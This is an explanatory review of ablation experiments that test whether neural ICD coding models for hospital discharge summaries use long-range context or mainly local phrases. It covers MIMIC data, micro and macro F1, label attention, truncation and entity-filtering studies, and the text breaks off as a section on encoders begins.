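# Do clinical-text classifiers read the whole document? Ablation tests on automatic ICD coding

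## Coding hospital notes, and what understanding the whole document would mean

Automatic ICD coding uses software to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to the documents from a hospital stay. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. The usual input is the discharge summary, which a doctor writes when a patient leaves hospital. It is often well over a thousand words long. Since about 2017, most research systems have been neural networks trained on summaries that human coders had already coded.

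These networks might relate the parts of a summary to one another, as a person does when following a patient's story from admission to discharge, or they might do little more than detect short phrases that each point to a code. Accuracy scores alone do not show which is happening, so researchers try to find out by removing parts of the model or its input and measuring how the score changes.

### What the codes are for, and how people assign them

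An ICD code is a short string that stands for one diagnosis or, in some national versions, one procedure. E03.9 is hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid) of unspecified kind. According to WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)*, its uses include statistics on illness and death, payment, planning services, monitoring quality and safety, and research. In the United States, hospitals group the ICD codes of a stay into a single payment category, and each category has its own rate (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, 2025).

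Human coders follow a fixed procedure. *Automated clinical coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022) lists the four steps of the British National Health Service standard as analyse, locate, assign and verify. It reports that coders in Scotland take seven or eight minutes a case, while *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 30 minutes for American inpatient stays. *Code Like Humans* also describes how coders find the right code. The American version of ICD-10 has over 70,000 diagnosis codes, so nobody works from memory. The coder finds a codeable condition in the notes, such as sepsis, and looks it up in an alphabetical index. Sepsis has many codes, including A22.7 if anthrax caused it and T81.44 if it followed a procedure. The coder goes back to the notes to see which applies, then checks the hierarchical list of codes for a more specific entry,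 because only the most specific code is allowed.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Documents to Spans* that coders standardise what doctors have already documented and do not draw new clinical conclusions. Much of coding is therefore a matter of finding the right phrase. If the doctor wrote "atrial fibrillation", the coder can code it without understanding the rest of the patient's case. The review *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* makes a similar distinction between explicit diagnoses, which can map directly to codes, and symptoms, history and test results, which may help a coder choose between several plausible codes. Dong and colleagues point out that coders sometimes have to connect separate pieces of information, which may even contradict each other.

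Human coders also work from the full chart, including progress notes and radiology reports, whereas most models get only the discharge summary. When Zhang and colleagues had a large language model search MIMIC-IV summaries for text supporting each assigned code, it found none for 20.6% of the assignments. The language model may have missed some supporting text, but a good share of the assigned codes probably rest on documents that the coding model never receives.

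### The MIMIC data

Nearly all the evidence comes from two public collections of de-identified records from one Boston hospital. MIMIC-III covers intensive care stays from 2001 to 2012 and uses ICD-9, an older version with fewer codes. MIMIC-IV covers roughly 2008 to 2019, with some stays coded in ICD-9 and others in ICD-10. Researchers still rely on these collections, and *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) tests its method on both. The word counts below come from *Mimic-IV-ICD* (Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), and all other counts come from *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026).

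| | MIMIC-III, ICD-9 | MIMIC-IV, ICD-9 | MIMIC-IV, ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 52,712 | 209,326 | 122,278 |
| Average words per summary | 1,462 | 1,460 | 1,662 |
| Different codes | 8,925 | 11,324 | 26,085 |
| Codes that occur fewer than ten times | 5,244 | 5,174 | 18,143 |
| Average codes per summary | 15.9 | 13.4 | 16.0 |

Some codes are much more common than others. In the ICD-10 data, about 70% of the codes occur fewer than ten times, and Nguyen and colleagues found that half of them label at most three summaries. A network of any design can't learn much about a disease from three examples.

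Researchers therefore use two versions of the task. The full-code task asks for all the codes in the data, although some benchmarks drop those that occur fewer than ten times, so "full" may mean 26,000 ICD-10 codes in one paper and 8,000 in another. The top-50 task keeps only the 50 most frequent codes and the summaries that have at least one of them. In MIMIC-III, that leaves about 8,000 training summaries with an average of 5.7 codes each. This version takes less compute and is much easier, and many experiments on model components use it. But Gan and colleagues calculated that the top 50 codes make up only 33.92% of all code occurrences in MIMIC-III, and that no hospital stay has all its codes among them. They also found that some models rank differently on the two tasks. Top-50 results cover only common conditions, many of which have familiar names.

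The reference codes used to score classifiers contain errors. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, estimated that coders had under-coded the most frequent MIMIC-III codes by up to 35%.

### Micro and macro F1

Both of the usual scores build on F1, which balances two failings: assigning codes that are wrong and missing codes that are right. With TP for correct assignments (true positives), FP for wrong ones (false positives) and FN for missed ones (false negatives),

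F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

Suppose a test set has 100 summaries and only two codes. Hypertension applies to 40 summaries. The model correctly assigns it to 36 of them, misses the other 4, and wrongly assigns it to 4 summaries where it doesn't apply, so its F1 for hypertension is 72 / (72 + 4 + 4) = 0.90. A rare metabolic disorder applies to 2 summaries and the model never assigns it, so the F1 for that code is 0.

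Micro F1 pools all the decisions before computing the score. With 36 correct, 4 wrong and 6 missed, that gives 72 / 82 = 0.88. Macro F1 computes a score for each code and then averages them, which gives (0.90 + 0) / 2 = 0.45 for the same output.

The gap between micro and macro F1 is much wider in real data. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, calculated that a system that was perfect on the 500 most common codes in MIMIC-III and ignored the other 8,000 or so would have a micro F1 of 0.842 and a macro F1 of 0.052. So an experimenter could remove a part of a model that matters only for rare codes and see almost no change in micro F1.

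As an example of current performance, Liu and Nguyen report a micro F1 of 57.1 and a macro F1 of 11.2 (out of 100) for their model on all 26,000 ICD-10 codes. Comparing macro scores across papers takes extra care because, according to *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), earlier work calculated macro F1 in a suboptimal way, and correcting the calculation doubled the score.

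### How a standard coding model works

*A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes almost all neural coding systems as an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder turns the words into vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder turns the vectors into codes. The details vary between systems.

First, software splits the summary into words or word pieces and gives each a starting vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. The encoder then produces a new vector for each position, usually mixing in information from neighbouring words. How far away that information can come from depends on the design. CAML (Mullenbach et al., 2018) uses a convolution, which slides a narrow window along the text. The best setting was a window of ten words, so each vector contains information only from within that window. PLM-ICD (Huang, Tsai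 and Chen, 2022) uses a pretrained transformer, a type of network in which every word can draw on every other word in the input. Such transformers typically accept at most 512 word pieces, so PLM-ICD cuts the summary into chunks, encodes each one separately, and joins the resulting vectors end to end. Each vector therefore contains information only from its own chunk.

Either way, the result is a matrix S whose columns s₁, s₂, …, sₘ are the vectors for the m positions. The decoder must then turn perhaps 1,500 vectors into a decision about each code. The standard method is label attention, which weights the words separately for each code. The model learns two vectors for each code, u to find the relevant positions and b to judge what is there.

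a = softmax(Sᵀu)

v = Σ aᵢsᵢ

probability = sigmoid(b·v)

The product Sᵀu gives each position a relevance score for this code. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The second line uses these weights to average the position vectors into one summary vector v for this code. In the last line, the model multiplies v by b, and the sigmoid function converts the result into a probability. CAML also adds a constant before the sigmoid, and PLM-ICD puts an extra layer before the relevance scores. If the probability passes a threshold, often 0.5, the model assigns the code. The model makes thousands of these yes/no decisions in parallel, one for each code, and none uses another as input.

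The exponential can concentrate the weight on very few positions. In a summary of 1,500 positions where one word scores 10 and the rest score 0, that word gets e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 1,499), or about 94% of the weight. The decision then depends almost entirely on that position and whatever the encoder has mixed into it.

Because v is a weighted sum, b·v equals Σ aᵢ(b·sᵢ). The document's score is therefore a weighted average of the scores b·sᵢ at each position, and it can't exceed the highest of them. Two distant passages can both add weight in favor of a code, and together they may outweigh neutral text elsewhere. But label attention cannot check how one passage bears on the other, for instance whether "the tablet" on the last page is the drug named on the first. That link can affect the decision only if the encoder has already captured it in one of the sᵢ. The encoder can do this only within ten words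 in CAML and within one chunk in PLM-ICD.

Mullenbach and colleagues designed label attention on the conjecture that the important information for a code may be in short snippets anywhere in the document, with different snippets for different codes. Liu and Nguyen still build on it in 2026. Label attention's success fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because a design that can only use snippets will look like a snippet detector whatever the task requires.

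### An invented discharge summary

The following summary is made up, and far shorter than a real one.

> An ECG on arrival showed atrial fibrillation in this 71-year-old woman. The team started diltiazem tablets on day one to slow her heart. A CT scan of the chest showed no pulmonary embolism. She had breast cancer in 2009, treated with surgery, and has had no recurrence. She takes levothyroxine at home. On day five she developed a widespread rash, a reaction to the tablet from day one, and the team stopped the drug.

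This example compares how a crude phrase detector and a careful human coder would code the same six sentences. The detector has a list of disease and drug names, each tied to a code, and ignores all the text around them. The codes are from the American version of ICD-10.

| In the text | Phrase detector | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | I48.91, atrial fibrillation | I48.91 |
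| No pulmonary embolism | I26.99, pulmonary embolism | No code |
| Breast cancer in 2009, no recurrence | C50.919, breast cancer | Z85.3, personal history of breast cancer |
| Levothyroxine, with no diagnosis | E03.9, hypothyroidism | No code yet; checks the chart or asks the doctor |
| Rash, a reaction to the tablet from day one | R21, rash | L27.0, widespread rash due to a drug, and T46.1X5A, adverse effect of a calcium-channel blocker |

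The detector finds one of the careful reader's four codes, misses the other three and adds four wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.22. If a clinic letter elsewhere in the chart names hypothyroidism, the hospital's coder will have seen it and included E03.9 in the answer key. The detector's guess from the drug then counts as correct, and its F1 rises to 0.40 even though its predictions are the same.

The example is not a fair test of the detector, because five of its six sentences are deliberately difficult. A real summary with sixteen codes may have a dozen plain mentions and one or two hard cases, and the same crude program would do fairly well on it. How often hard cases occur in real summaries is an empirical question.

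### Valid cues, spurious cues and links across the document

A local cue is a word or short phrase that is enough to trigger a code without the rest of the document. "Atrial fibrillation" in the first sentence of a note is a valid local cue because it states the doctor's diagnosis, and a human coder would point to the same two words. A model that relies on them is working as intended, so showing that a model uses local cues does not by itself show that anything is wrong with it.

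Levothyroxine is a thyroid hormone, and most people who take it have an underactive thyroid, so the drug and the code E03.9 will appear together across thousands of training summaries. A network will readily learn the association. But the drug is not a documented diagnosis, and it doesn't settle which code applies. A patient whose thyroid has been removed takes the same hormone but belongs under E89.0. A feature like this, which correlates with a code in the training data but is not evidence for it, is called a spurious cue. Nguyen and colleagues print part of a real MIMIC-IV summary that carries codes for hypothyroidism and depression. The printed part names neither condition, but its medication lists include levothyroxine and bupropion, an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe to people who want to stop smoking. The rest of the summary may well name both conditions, but a network could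 predict both codes correctly without using those mentions.

The rash is the only item in the invented summary that requires long-range integration, which means combining information from distant parts of a document to reach a decision. Sentence six describes a reaction to a tablet, but the drug is named in sentence two, so assigning T46.1X5A requires both sentences. In a real summary they might be a thousand words apart, with several other drugs mentioned in between.

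Some codes require information from across the document but less understanding of how it fits together. *Construction of a semi-automatic ICD-10 coding system* notes that coders often have to merge closely related diagnoses into a single combination code, and sometimes code each disease separately by mistake. For instance, hypertension and heart failure normally go together under I11.0. The two mentions may be far apart, but both only need to occur. A model could therefore assign the code by counting cues, without understanding how one statement refers to the other.

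The two remaining cases, the negated embolism and the old cancer, require context, since a list of disease names gets them wrong, but that context is nearby. The word that negates the embolism comes directly before it, and the year and "no recurrence" are in the same sentence as the cancer. CAML's ten-word window is wide enough for both. Handling negation well therefore shows that a model uses context, but not that it uses distant context, and a model that handles negation badly may be failing to use nearby words.

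### Coverage is something else again

Coverage is how much of the document the model processes. It differs from long-range integration, though people often confuse the two, usually by arguing that a model must be using long-range context if longer input improves its score. The improvement could come from coverage alone. CAML can scan 2,500 words through a window ten words wide, which gives it broad coverage, but it integrates nothing beyond that window except by averaging at the end. A transformer that gets only the first 512 word pieces can relate any two of them but will miss a diagnosis on the last page.

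How much of the document a model reads clearly matters. When Huang and colleagues cut the input of LAAT, a strong model from 2020, from 4,000 words to 512, its micro F1 on the full-code task fell from 57.5 to 47.3. One reason is that the evidence for codes is spread out. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), a study of passages that human coders had marked in inpatient records, found that, contrary to expectation, sufficient evidence did not cluster near the beginning.

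The distance over which the model can connect words seems to matter much less. *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (Dai, Darkner and colleagues, 2022) used Longformer, a transformer for long texts that connects most words only to a window of neighbours. On the top-50 task, shrinking that window from 512 word pieces to 32 lowered micro F1 from 68.5 to 67.9. This suggests that longer input helps mainly because it contains more cues. The experiment doesn't rule out long-range integration, because information can still travel further than 32 word pieces by passing from window to window through the layers, or through one special position that connects to the whole text.

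### What an ablation is

Both experiments are ablations, which remove or simplify one part of a model or its input and measure the change in performance. The part can be a stretch of text, a type of word, or a component of the network. For example, Dai and colleagues also trained their models with and without label attention. Label attention raised micro F1 by 1.1 points in Longformer and by 1.8 points in a model that encodes chunks of text and then relates them to one another.

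There are two ways to run an ablation test, and they measure different things. One is to take a trained model and delete part of its input at test time, without changing its weights. The other is to train a new model without that part.

If an experimenter deletes the words "atrial fibrillation" from every test summary, a model that learned to depend on them will probably miss the code often, and its score for that code will fall sharply. This result applies only to that model, and some of the drop may occur because the altered sentences are unlike anything in the training data, not because information is missing. If the experimenter also deletes the words from the training summaries and trains a new model, the new model will learn to use substitutes, such as diltiazem, blood thinners or a mention of an irregular pulse, and its score may drop only a little. That would show that a model can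 do well on the benchmark without the phrase, but not that the first model made no use of it.

Testing a component of the network often requires retraining the model without it. The last layer of a coding model is trained to score the vectors that label attention produces, so if someone removes label attention from the finished model, that layer receives input it was not trained to use. Researchers therefore almost always retrain when they test architecture. When they test which words a prediction depends on, they usually delete words and leave the model unchanged.

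## Giving the model less text

The simplest ablation shortens the input text and leaves the network unchanged. Some researchers cut every summary off at a fixed length, while others keep only the phrases that look relevant to coding. They usually train a new model on the shortened text, so the results measure how well a model can do with less of each summary.

### Cutting the summary short

Truncation was first used because ordinary pretrained transformers accept at most 512 word pieces. *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding* (Pascual, Luck and Wattenhofer, 2021) tested which 512 to keep. It used PubMedBERT, a transformer pretrained on medical research articles, for top-50 coding on MIMIC-III, where the median summary has 2,500 word pieces. The paper compared three excerpts of each summary: the first 512 word pieces ("front"), the last 512 ("back"), and the first 256 plus the last 256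 ("mixed"). A separate copy of PubMedBERT processed each excerpt, and a small network turned the output into code probabilities.

They report AUC instead of F1. For a single code, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random summary with the code above a random summary without it. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. Differences in AUC can't be compared directly with differences in F1.

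Of the three pieces, the front did best, the mixed piece came close, and the back scored more than three points below the front. None of the pieces includes the middle of a long summary, so the experiment doesn't measure how much evidence is there. Combining pieces raised the micro AUC from about 86.9 for the front alone to 88.1 for the front and back together and 88.6 for all three.

The last of these gains, half a point, is surprising because the front and back pieces already contain all the text in the mixed piece. The gain might come from links between the opening of the summary and its end, which the transformer can relate only in the mixed piece. Pascual and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the combined model has more parameters. They used a single random seed, and half a point is too small a difference to decide between the two explanations.

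LAAT, which read up to 4,000 words, had a micro AUC of 94.6. Pascual and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving PubMedBERT the whole summary in consecutive chunks, but the micro AUC fell to 68.7 and the macro AUC to 50.5, about what guessing would give. This drop is not evidence that more text does harm, because the transformer learned almost nothing in training. It was trained on one chunk at a time and had to predict all the summary's codes from it, including codes whose evidence was in another chunk. PLM-ICD later avoided the problem by training on all the chunks of a summary together.

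*ICDBigBird* (Michalopoulos, Malyska and colleagues, 2022) used a transformer called BigBird that accepts 4,096 word pieces. On the top-50 task, the full model had a micro F1 of 69.6 and a macro F1 of 63.1. With BigBird limited to 512 word pieces, the scores fell to 52.1 and 44.9, about the same as those of BERT, an ordinary short-input transformer. The paper doesn't specify whether the 512-piece version kept label attention. If it did, the shorter input lowered micro F1 by 17.5 points. If it didn't, the drop was 12.7 points, because the long-input version scored 64.8 without label attention. This is in line with the ten points that LAAT lost to a similar cut.

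These are big losses, but they could have been much bigger. Suppose that every code had exactly one piece of evidence, placed at random in the summary. A model that read a fifth of the text would then find a fifth of the codes. Even if it never assigned a wrong code, its score would be

F1 = 2·0.2 / (2·0.2 + 0 + 0.8) = 0.33.

BigBird scored 0.52 on roughly a fifth of the text. Some of that score comes from guessing, since common codes are fairly likely to be right on the top-50 task, and some summaries are short enough to lose little text. But a good part of the score probably comes from repetition. A summary may give the same diagnosis in the patient's history, in the account of the stay and in the final list of diagnoses, so a model that misses one mention can use another.

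Sammani, Bagheri and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic multilabel detection of ICD10 codes in Dutch cardiology discharge letters*, shortened the text in a more natural way, by keeping only the paragraph in which the doctor sums up the case. This is the passage most likely to stand in for the rest. Using 5,548 letters from a hospital in Utrecht, with an average of 936 words, they trained a recurrent network (one that reads a text word by word) on either the whole letter or the summary paragraph alone. The whole letter gave better results, especially for risk factors such as diabetes and hypertension, which doctors seldom mention in the summary.

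A sample letter in the paper shows how this happens. A line near the top lists smoking, diabetes, hypertension and high cholesterol, each followed by a minus sign or a question mark. The summary at the end names the heart attack and the procedure that treated it, but lists no secondary diagnoses. A network that reads only the ending therefore misses any risk factor in the upper line, although using that line doesn't require relating it to anything else in the letter.

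So the gain in the Dutch letters seems to come from covering more of the text. The same goes for adding the back of the summary to the front in PubMedBERT, since a separate copy of the model encoded each piece and words in one couldn't affect how words in the other were encoded. BigBird's result is harder to interpret, because the longer input let the model both read more text and connect words across it.

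### Are long documents harder to code?

Pascual and colleagues named the length of discharge summaries as the main obstacle for transformers. Two years later, *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. It retrained leading models under identical conditions and analysed their prediction errors, partly to check earlier papers' assumptions. All the models struggled with rare codes, but long documents had a negligible impact on performance.

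The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. A truncation experiment compares a model's performance on the same summary with and without most of the text, while an analysis of errors compares different summaries with each other. A model may code a 900-word summary and a 3,000-word summary equally well when it reads both in full, but do badly on both when they are cut to 400 words. The first result would mean that length does not make coding much harder, and the second that the missing words contained evidence.

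In the error analysis, models did barely worse on long summaries than on short ones. Related statements can be further apart in a long summary, with more irrelevant text between them, so the models should have done clearly worse if many codes depended on connecting such statements and models were bad at it. One of those two assumptions is therefore probably wrong. The models are unlikely to be good at connecting distant statements, because several standard designs cannot do so beyond a short window or a single chunk. More likely, few of the codes in the data require it.

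This inference is weaker than it looks, though, because long summaries differ from short ones in other ways. They tend to describe complicated stays, which have more codes, and a summary with more codes is easier to score well on. For example, if a model finds 60% of the correct codes and adds six wrong ones to every summary, its F1 is 12 / (12 + 6 + 4) = 0.55 on a summary with ten correct codes and 24 / (24 + 6 + 8) = 0.63 on one with twenty, although it finds the same share of the correct codes in both. Long summaries may also repeat each diagnosis more often. Either effect could hide a model's difficulty with long text.

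### Removing copies

Some of the length is duplicated text, because doctors copy and paste from earlier notes. This is called "note bloat". Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022), in *“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, used two methods to remove duplicated text from hospital notes and looked at the effect on four prediction tasks. Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, describe the effect on performance as negligible or even positive.

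A second copy of a sentence adds no information, so removing it should barely lower a model's score, whether or not the model relates one part of a document to another. But duplication does affect how to interpret other ablations. If an experimenter removes one mention of a disease and the score doesn't fall, the model may have used another mention.

### Keeping only the clinical phrases

Douglas and colleagues removed far more than copied text. They cite an estimate that as little as 10% of a discharge summary is relevant to coding, and they built a three-step filter to find the relevant part.

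A transformer first finds entities, which are short stretches of text that name something clinical. It sorts them into disorders, abnormal findings, normal findings, procedures, medications and "health context", which includes smoking, allergies, past illnesses and the circumstances of an injury. An author with a medical degree marked 85,328 entities in 400 MIMIC-IV summaries to train the transformer.

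A second transformer then does assertion classification. It uses each entity's original sentence to classify the condition as present, absent, possible, hypothetical (as in "return if you develop a fever") or somebody else's. Annotators labelled about a fifth of the entities in the data for this task as absent and another sixth as hypothetical.

Finally, the software removes the normal findings and everything absent or hypothetical. It puts "Possible:" in front of uncertain diagnoses and "Family history:" in front of relatives' diseases. It then writes the remaining entities in their original order under the original section headings, each with a marker for its category. From the invented summary in the previous section, such a filter would probably keep phrases such as "atrial fibrillation", "started diltiazem tablets", "breast cancer in 2009", "levothyroxine" and "widespread rash". It would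 drop the pulmonary embolism, because the scan had ruled it out.

The coding model was PLM-CA, a close relative of PLM-ICD with a modified form of label attention. Douglas and colleagues trained it on full MIMIC-IV summaries and again on the filtered lists, using ICD-10 codes. They then repeated the training with various changes to the lists. The table gives the results. The scores for the changed lists are calculated from the drops they report.

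| Input to the coding model | Median words | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full summary | 1,627 | 59.6 | 26.1 |
| Filtered list of entities | 353 | 58.8 | 24.8 |
| List without assertion filtering | over 353 | 58.7 | 23.6 |
| Filtered list in random order | 353 | 57.3 | 21.8 |
| Disorders, procedures and abnormal findings | 241 | 55.2 | 22.2 |
| Disorders, procedures and health context | 173 | 55.3 | 22.0 |
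| Disorders, procedures and medications | 160 | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| Disorders and procedures only | 112 | 52.1 | 20.8 |

Removing 78% of the words lowered micro F1 by 0.8 points and macro F1 by 1.3 points, and cut the training time from 28.8 hours to 10.9. The full-text and filtered models each did better on some codes, but Douglas and colleagues found no clear pattern in which ones.

They found the differences in score between these two models statistically significant. But they trained each model only once, and their test accounts for chance in the test-set predictions, not for variation between training runs. Differences of a tenth or two in the table are too small to mean anything.

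The loss of 0.8 points may overestimate or underestimate how much the discarded text contributed. The filter's F1 was 83.5 for finding disorders and only 69.5 for health context, so some of the loss must come from phrases that it should have kept. But a list a fifth as long as the summary also spans about a fifth as many chunks, so two statements that were once far apart are more likely to end up in the same chunk, where the encoder can relate them. Any gain from those connections would offset part of the loss from the discarded words.

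The bottom rows of the table show which kinds of phrase the score depends on. Disorders and procedures alone take up 112 words, about 7% of the median summary, and give 87% of the full-text micro F1. This is still 6.7 points below the score for the complete list, the largest loss in the table. Much of the loss is probably because the shorter list leaves out information needed for some codes. ICD-10 has separate codes for smoking history, allergies, transplants and accidents, which the health-context phrases name directly. A model can't easily assign the smoking code if "smokes 2 packs of cigarettes daily" is missing from its input. Adding health context back recovers 3.2 points with only 61 more words.

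Adding medications to disorders and procedures raises micro F1 by 1.2 points but lowers macro F1 by 1.0. This may be because drug names help identify common conditions, as levothyroxine does for hypothyroidism, but are a poor guide to rare ones. Each row reports only one training run, so the results are only weak evidence for this explanation.

### Leaving the negated phrases in

Removing assertion filtering lowered micro F1 by only 0.1 points, even though the coding model then received every entity found in the first step, including conditions the patient did not have. The annotation guidelines excluded the negating word from the span, so "no evidence of pneumonia" yielded just "pneumonia". The coding model presumably received many such names with nothing to distinguish them from real diagnoses.

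Negation may still matter in coding, because there are other explanations for this result. Many negated phrases in hospital notes come from routine questions and examinations ("denies chest pain", "no fever"). Such symptoms rarely get a code when the doctor has found an underlying disease, so a model can learn to give them little weight whether or not the patient has them. The input also still contains the section headings and the neighbouring entities. A real diagnosis is likely to appear several times under different headings, while a ruled-out one may appear once.

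The drop of 1.2 points in macro F1 is larger, which fits the idea that these workarounds fail for rare codes. A model with thousands of examples of pneumonia can learn to recognize a true case from everything that accompanies it. With a dozen examples of a rare disease, it must rely mostly on the name, which is misleading when the "no" before it has been removed.

### Why shuffling costs the most, and why it costs so little

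In another variant, Douglas and colleagues put the entities and headings in random order before training. Micro F1 fell by 1.5 points and macro F1 by 3.0, the largest drops from any change that kept the filtered entities.

Shuffling removes several kinds of information at once. Each entity loses its section, so "myocardial infarction" could be either past medical history or the reason for the present stay, which have different codes. Two entities that the filter took from one statement, such as a fracture and the fall that caused it, were adjacent in the original list and may now be hundreds of words apart. The order of events is also lost. Douglas and colleagues reasonably take the result as evidence that local context matters, but shuffling removes both local and distant order, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

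Yet a model trained on the shuffled lists of phrases, which contain no intact sentences, reaches a micro F1 of 57.3, or 96% of the score of a model trained on the full text. For most of the code assignments that count towards micro F1, the narrative of the stay seems to be unnecessary.

One reason is that each phrase stays intact. The annotators included details such as severity and body part in the spans, so "acute right lower lobe pneumonia" moves around the list as a unit, and ICD-10 codes often require these details. "Possible:" and "Family history:" are also part of an entity's text.

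The other reason is that some combinations of facts don't depend on order. A model can assign the combination code for hypertension and heart failure wherever the two appear in the list. After shuffling, the transformer can still relate any two phrases in the same chunk, and label attention can add up evidence from all the phrases. Shuffling is therefore a good way to test whether a model needs sequence and sections, but it doesn't test well whether the model needs to combine facts.

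The larger drop in macro F1 suggests that performance falls more on rare codes. Many rare codes are specific versions of common ones, and the detail that separates them may be in the next phrase or in the heading.

### Cruder filters lose more

Wiegreffe, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Concept Extraction for Document-Level Coding*, had done a similar experiment with a much simpler filter. They used cTAKES, a widely used program that looks up phrases in medical dictionaries. With SNOMED, a very large clinical vocabulary, it recognised about 35% of the words in MIMIC-III summaries. When they blanked out all the other words, the micro F1 of CAML on the full-code task fell from 54.2 to 43.0. (Douglas and colleagues quote this loss as nine points of micro F1, but nine points is the drop in average precision, a different measure. The drop in micro F1 is 11.3.)

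Filtering with a dictionary kept 35% of the words and lowered the score by eleven points, while a trained filter kept 22% and lowered it by less than one. The two experiments differ in their data, code sets and coding models, so the gap doesn't reflect the filters alone. CAML may have been more affected by the removed words because its window covers only ten words, and blanking leaves the remaining words in their original positions, separated by blanks. But the choice of words surely matters. General vocabularies contain entries as broad as "patient", and a dictionary lookup can miss abbreviations and unusual wordings that a trained filter picks up.

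Wiegreffe and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, blanking out the recognised words and keeping the other 65%. Micro F1 was 44.3, slightly higher than with the recognised words alone. Each part alone gives around four fifths of the full score, so the two parts must carry a lot of the same information. For instance, a diagnosis that the dictionary recognises in one place may appear elsewhere as an abbreviation that it doesn't. An experimenter who ran only one half of this test could have concluded that either set of words was indispensable.

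They also tried a dictionary limited to ICD-9 terms, which matched about 19 phrases per summary, or 1.26% of the words. CAML scored 19.6 with those words alone and 52.6 with everything except them. They then tested the dictionary without any learning, taking the codes it attached to the phrases as the final answer. This real version of the crude phrase detector from the previous section had a micro F1 of 8.8. One problem was the level of detail. For example, the dictionary would return the general code for heart failure where the hospital had assigned the code for acute systolic heart failure. Even if trained models do rely mainly on short phrases, they must be doing something more useful with them than looking them up.

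Douglas and colleagues describe another system, by Nath and colleagues (2023), that treated each entity in isolation and matched it to the code with the closest official description. On the top-50 task, it scored about 20 points below PLM-ICD in both micro and macro F1. But unlike PLM-ICD, it also didn't train on coded summaries, so it couldn't learn how the coders at one hospital use their codes.

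### Windows around each phrase

A middle option is to keep each entity and a few of the words around it. *Entity Anchored ICD Coding* (DeYoung, Shing and colleagues, 2022) starts with the output of an Amazon tool that finds medical conditions in a note and attaches candidate ICD-10 codes to them. For each mention, the base model reads the entity, a small window of surrounding text and the description of the candidate code, then accepts or rejects the code.

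On MIMIC-III summaries that professional coders had recoded for the study, the base model had a micro F1 of 60.6, compared with 38.4 for CAML. This comparison overstates the benefit of using windows, because CAML had only 567 training documents instead of its usual 47,000 or so, and it can't predict codes that are missing from its training data, as many of the test codes were. The base model could use the descriptions of codes it hadn't seen in training, and it only had to classify candidates that the tool had already picked.

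Comparing the base model with its extensions is more informative. The aggregation model, one of these extensions, encodes each mention in its own window, as before, then gathers all the mentions that point to the same code, relates their vectors to one another and makes a single decision. This raised micro F1 from 60.6 to 71.5 on the MIMIC-III documents, and from 64.6 to 76.6 on a second set of outpatient documents. Gains this large suggest that a single mention and its surrounding window do not give a coder enough information.

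This is a limited kind of long-range integration, since the model brings together only mentions with the same candidate code. In one of the paper's examples, a seven-year-old boy has taken an overdose of an allergy drug and arrives with nausea and vomiting. The coders gave the overdose a code and marked the nausea as irrelevant for billing because the overdose explained it. But when the aggregation model classifies the nausea, it doesn't compare it with the mention of the overdose unless both fall within the same window.

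DeYoung and colleagues also tried Longformer, which can relate an entity to the entire document. The better of their two versions scored 62.4 on the MIMIC-III documents and 75.5 on the outpatient ones, so wider context helped a little in one case and a lot in the other. These figures are not very stable. The test sets had only 22 and 41 documents, and a change to the training objective meant to improve the aggregation model lowered its MIMIC-III score from 71.5 to 64.9.

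### The filter has already read the context

In the system that Douglas and colleagues tested, the words on the coding model's list are not isolated, and the coding model is not the only part that processes text. Their result therefore doesn't show that a coding model needs only a list of isolated words.

The transformer that finds the entities processes runs of consecutive sentences, up to 512 word pieces at a time. It uses that text to determine where an entity begins and ends, which of the six categories it belongs to, and which modifiers go with it. For example, "History of renal transplant" is one entity, and so is "Ibuprofen was held". The assertion classifier then uses the sentence around each entity to determine whether the patient has the condition, might have it, or has a relative who had it. These two networks process much of the context before the coding model receives the list,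 and they either include the result in the phrase or delete the phrase.

A fair test of isolated words would have to take away all of this help in one experiment, by stripping the modifiers, removing the section headings, restoring the negated phrases and shuffling what remained. Douglas and colleagues made some of these changes one at a time, but the losses from separate changes can't be added up. When only the headings or only the modifiers are removed, the model might still rely on the other.

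However, the filter mostly uses nearby context. The assertion classifier takes one sentence as input, and the entity finder takes a passage that is usually much shorter than the summary. Neither has to link a statement on the last page to one on the first. In the invented summary, the filter would keep both the diltiazem and the rash, but the list would not record that one caused the other. The coding model would still have to infer that link, and a loss of 0.8 points in micro F1 does not show whether it can.

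## Replacing the sentence encoder with simpler word features

The filtering experiments fed even the shortest phrase lists to a transformer, which could still relate the phrases to one another. Another ablation keeps the text but simplifies the encoder. If coding depends on how the parts of a sentence or document fit together, a model should do much worse when its encoder ignores word order or uses it only within a few words.

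### Five encoders and one sentence

The invented summary includes the sentence "A CT scan of the chest showed no pulmonary embolism," so the model should not assign the code for an embolism. This example shows how much word order each common type of encoder can use.

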